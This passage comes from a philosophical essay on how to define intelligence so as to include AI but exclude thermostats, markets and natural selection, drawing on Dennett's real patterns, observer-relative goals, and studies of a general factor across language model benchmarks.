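The best way to exclude the thermostat, the market and natural selection but keep AI is to require both broad, adaptive behavior and efficient learning. On present evidence, these conditions also exclude slime molds, plants and ant colonies, though better evidence of learning could change that. Adding Block's condition would exclude his lookup table without clearly changing the verdict on any real case.

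Requiring internal testing would exclude the simple organisms more firmly, but it might also exclude bees and crows. Requiring goals based on metabolism would give almost the opposite of the wanted result, because it admits bacteria and excludes every AI system in the table.

### Choosing conditions to fit the verdict

If someone adds a new condition whenever an unwelcome case turns up, the definition reflects only their opinions. Block makes a similar complaint about excluding his lookup table by requiring intelligent systems to avoid searches that grow out of control. He calls this condition ad hoc because a different counterexample might need another condition.

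Still, it is reasonable to test a definition against clear cases. Block points out that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, people could reject it without having a better one. People can object in the same way to a definition of intelligence that includes thermostats, but less decisively, because some people are willing to call a thermostat very slightly intelligent.

A condition is more convincing if there are reasons for it besides which cases it includes or excludes. Coelho Mollo holds that a definition shouldn't favor any species, origin or mechanism in advance, and that it should refine the way scientists already use the word. Breadth and learning fit these standards well, because definitions from several sciences include them. A requirement for metabolism favors living things from the start, so it fits them poorly. The wish to include AI also needs a justification.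 Coelho Mollo's is that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers could learn more from one another if they shared a concept of intelligence, though he allows that there may be no single concept that suits them all.

Another question is whether people would keep a condition after it gave a result they disliked. Suppose someone excludes plants for being unable to learn by association, and several laboratories then find that peas learn to connect a fan with light. If that person immediately looked for another reason to exclude plants, they were not relying on learning.

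## Whether intelligence is a matter of degree, of the observer or a natural kind

Coelho Mollo would set the threshold for intelligence wherever the word begins to help researchers. Even if the threshold is partly up to researchers, how intelligent a system is need not be, because people can choose where to draw a line on a scale without choosing where anything falls on it. Cooks may disagree about when water becomes hot, but water at 80 °C is warmer than water at 40 °C whoever measures it. So temperature comes in degrees without depending on an observer. A property can also depend on an observer without coming in degrees, as whether a coin is foreign depends on which country you are in.

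Intelligence could also come in degrees without having a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define it much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that any way of weighting the goals and environments is arbitrary. To compare a self-driving car that can't play chess with a chess program that can't find its way to city hall, someone could combine each system's abilities into one score, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

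The total then depends on who chooses the weights, but how well a system does at each task does not. A system that did better than another at every task would rank higher whatever the weights. The learner in the invented lamp example falls just short of this, because the thermostat did slightly better in one of the four environments.

### Goals that depend on who is looking

A stronger claim is that whether a system has a goal at all depends on the observer. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2020) starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The word "computational" excludes physical strength and toughness. Sutton proposes that a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms.

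Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on an earlier version, applies this to a thermostat. A resident of the house does best to think of it as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts, so the thermostat has a goal in relation to the resident but not the technician.

By this standard, nearly all the disputed cases have goals from some observer's point of view. An economist can predict where prices will settle without following each trader, and a biologist can predict which seeds will become common in a dry climate without following each plant. The slime mold may have a goal for a teacher describing the maze experiment but not for a physicist calculating the flow through its tubes. AI agents have goals for almost everyone, since hardly anyone could predict their actions from billions of weights.

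Under Sutton's proposal, if engineers found an easy way to predict an AI agent's behavior from its weights, the agent would no longer have goals in relation to them, even if it behaved as before. This is odd, but Sutton could accept it because he treats a goal as a relation between a system and an observer. That makes goals a poor basis for comparing the intelligence of two systems, unless the observer stays the same.

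### Intelligence as a human label

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam treat intelligence as relative to the observer. They consider it a label for a mixture of traits, such as planning, communication and tool use, that helped human ancestors survive. These traits occur together in people, so someone who speaks a complex language can very likely also plan a meal, but a sea otter's use of tools is much weaker evidence about whether it can count.

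Desmond and Haslam think people notice intelligence when something solves a problem in a way they didn't expect. A slime mold in a maze seems intelligent until biologists explain how it got through. California ground squirrels seem clever when they disguise their scent by rubbing themselves with chewed rattlesnake skin. The same squirrels freeze in front of cars, which seems stupid, although freezing usually protects them from predators that notice movement.

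Surprise may often explain why people call something intelligent. It may even have led Sunder, whose random traders did unexpectedly well, to see intelligence in the structure of markets. But it doesn't explain what the word means. Someone who loses at chess to the same friend every week stops being surprised but doesn't conclude that the friend has become less intelligent. People who stop calling a chess computer intelligent may have a better reason than familiarity, such as learning that it can't do anything but play chess.

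In one of Desmond and Haslam's own examples, some jumping spiders plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when they can no longer see the prey. Desmond and Haslam point out that the spiders were doing this before any person noticed. The spiders' ability therefore does not depend on people, although whether to call it intelligent may.

They also compare intelligence to a rainbow, which a person can see only from the right angle to the sun. This comparison supports a more moderate view than theirs, because people can be right or wrong about something that depends on a viewpoint. Anyone who knows where the sun, rain and observer are can calculate where the rainbow will appear, and a camera in the observer's place will record it.

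### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a view of this kind about beliefs and desires. He starts with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows a series of black bars. A computer then adds some random errors. Sending the picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits. It may take fewer to send a short rule for drawing the bars, followed by the exceptions. If each dot has a probability $p$ of having the wrong color, the exceptions take on average at least this many bits:

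$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1% of them are wrong, 730 if 25% are, and 900 if half are. In the last case the rule saves nothing, because the errors have destroyed the bars. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if no one has thought of that description. Whether anyone notices the pattern does depend on the observer. People see the bars at once but would probably miss them if the same data arrived as a string of letters and digits.

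Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way. You can easily predict that someone will duck when you throw a brick at them if you assume they see it and want to avoid it, but trying to predict this by tracing every signal in their nervous system would be hopeless. Dennett contrasts such predictions with astrology, noting that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers describe in people's lives.

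On this view, it is correct to say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room near 20 °C, but this adds little because the rule for its switch is about as short. Describing a slime mold in a maze as having a goal is also less useful once we have the equations for its tubes. Such a description is much more useful for an AI agent that changes its plan several times before finishing a task.

### An observer who can calculate everything

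In "True Believers", Dennett tests his view with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from the motion of particles, so they never need the shortcut of attributing goals to people. If usefulness to the observer decides whether something has goals, people have none in relation to these Martians.

Dennett answers that the Martians could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, but would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. They have to know this to understand why the order matters. The Martians might also be able to calculate what would have followed from all those other movements, but they would then have found the pattern themselves, even though they didn't need it to make their predictions.

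The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life makes the example more exact. It is a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is at the next step, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error. Yet someone could in principle arrange the cells to work as a computer that plays chess. Anyone who recognized the arrangement could then predict the computer's next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

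This case also reveals a difficulty with the appeal to compression, because talking about chess doesn't shorten a complete record of the cells. The starting arrangement and the rule already determine everything that will happen. Talking about chess does save calculation, but only for someone who wants to know about the moves. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also argues that data scientists' practice undermines Dennett's use of compression to tell real patterns from bogus ones. A more modest version of Dennett's view survives, in which someone has to choose the question, much as someone has to choose a frame in the tests of agency, but it is then a fact that thinking about chess answers it with far less work.

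Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, go further and hold that there are no large-scale descriptions without observers. But their simplest observer only has to sense something, update its state and act on its surroundings, and a thermostat is one of their examples. If they are right, a description can depend on an observer without depending on a mind.

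Dennett accepts that the observer sometimes has a real choice between interpretations. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared two interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks interpretations can differ more than that. Two people may predict a friend's behavior equally well overall but disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each may dismiss their occasional failures as noise. If neither can improve, he thinks no further fact determines whose interpretation is right.

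An ant colony that stays on the longer of two paths could present the same problem. One biologist might say that the colony wants to reach food quickly and has made a mistake, while another might say that it wants to follow the strongest trail and has succeeded. Further experiments may or may not favor one description.

### What would make intelligence a natural kind

A pattern can be real without being a natural kind. The bars in Dennett's picture are real, but we can't learn about other bars by studying them. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties held together by some common mechanism. Robins, for example, share a diet, a song and a way of building nests because they have common ancestors and breed with one another. A robin that can't sing is still a robin, and a biologist who studies some robins can learn about the rest.

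To show that intelligence is a natural kind of this sort, researchers would have to find that the relevant abilities tend to occur together and that the same mechanism causes this in different systems. Coelho Mollo describes breadth, flexibility, goal-directedness and learning as a cluster of concepts that help define one another. That doesn't show that anything in the world causes the abilities to occur together.

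In people, the abilities measured by mental tests do go together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single score typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in such tests, and that there is evidence of a general factor in mice. He looked for one in language models by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, one score accounted for 90% of the variation. Using four of the benchmarks, he also compared models from different periods:

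| Release period | Models | Variation explained by one score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The decline coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. This training may have made mathematical ability less dependent on general knowledge, but four models are far too few to establish that. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier work found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests.

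These correlations are strong, but they don't show that a single ability causes them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose there are 100 independent, equally variable abilities, and each test score is the sum of 50 chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no general ability exists.

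Language models can also do well or badly at everything because they learn from similar texts and because newer models are usually better than older ones. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share of the variation in results explained by one score fell from 90% to 77%. So something besides steady progress over time connects the results, but it could still be the shared training text or the size of the models.

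These studies compare people only with other people and models only with other models, which is the larger gap in the evidence. If intelligence were a natural kind that included both, the same abilities would correlate in both. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared results from more than 80 models with a classification of human abilities, and found that abilities people regard as similar don't necessarily correlate in models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures, so we can infer less about a model than about a person from a high score on an intelligence test.

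Biologists could run a similar study on slime molds, to see whether those that find shorter paths also choose food better and habituate faster. They would have to rule out the possibility that healthy cells simply do everything better than sick ones.

### A shared mechanism or a shared description

Slime molds and ant colonies share one mechanism, at least in outline, since both find routes by positive feedback. The colored liquid in a maze also finds its route this way, so a natural kind based on this mechanism would include the liquid.

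It would also leave out language models. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors, which is closer to a thermostat's feedback than to an ant trail's. A mechanism defined broadly enough to cover slime molds, colonies and language models, such as "feedback", also covers the thermostat. For now, the three seem to share a description rather than a mechanism that would make them one kind.

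Those who think intelligence is a natural kind could instead look for demands that different systems share. Wings evolved separately in birds and insects, but aerodynamics constrains both, so engineers can generalize about wings without assuming that they work alike in every detail. Systems that solve problems may also share constraints. A slime mold between two strips of food and a gambler between two slot machines both have to decide how long to keep trying the option that looks worse. On this approach, the slime mold would have a claim to count as intelligent, but an ordinary thermostat would not, because it never tries anything new. Natural selection might also count, since mutation supplies new variants and selection favors those that already work. Researchers would still have to show that success at this problem predicts success at others.

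### Several kinds, or none

Pluralists think "intelligence" covers several different kinds, just as "jade" turned out to name two different minerals. Krakauer suggests describing intelligence in terms of dimensions, so that animals and machines can occupy different regions of a space of abilities. A pluralist could say that slime molds are good at finding efficient routes, colonies at combining what their members have found, AI agents at learning new tasks from instructions, markets at coordinating scattered knowledge, and natural selection at improving designs without foresight.

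Pluralism fits the evidence better than a single ranking does, but pluralists have to explain why all these abilities deserve the name "intelligence". Jewelers can justify calling two different minerals "jade" by pointing to their similar look and use. If pluralists can say only that people already use the word "intelligence" for all these abilities, they can't explain why a thermostat's control of temperature shouldn't count as another kind of intelligence.

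Eliminativists would drop the word "intelligence". Coelho Mollo rejects this position but admits its appeal, because researchers have studied intelligence for about a century and still struggle to say what they are studying. We would lose nothing by dropping the word for thermostats. For a slime mold, "most cells chose the richer strip" is more informative than "the cell is intelligent". We would lose more by dropping it for people, because one general score helps predict how they will do at school and at work, and for language models, because results on some benchmarks help predict results on others.

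An eliminativist could therefore keep separately named general scores for people and for models, and describe the other cases by what they do. Trewavas and Rosciglione would then have much less to disagree about, but biologists would still have to find out whether peas can learn by association.
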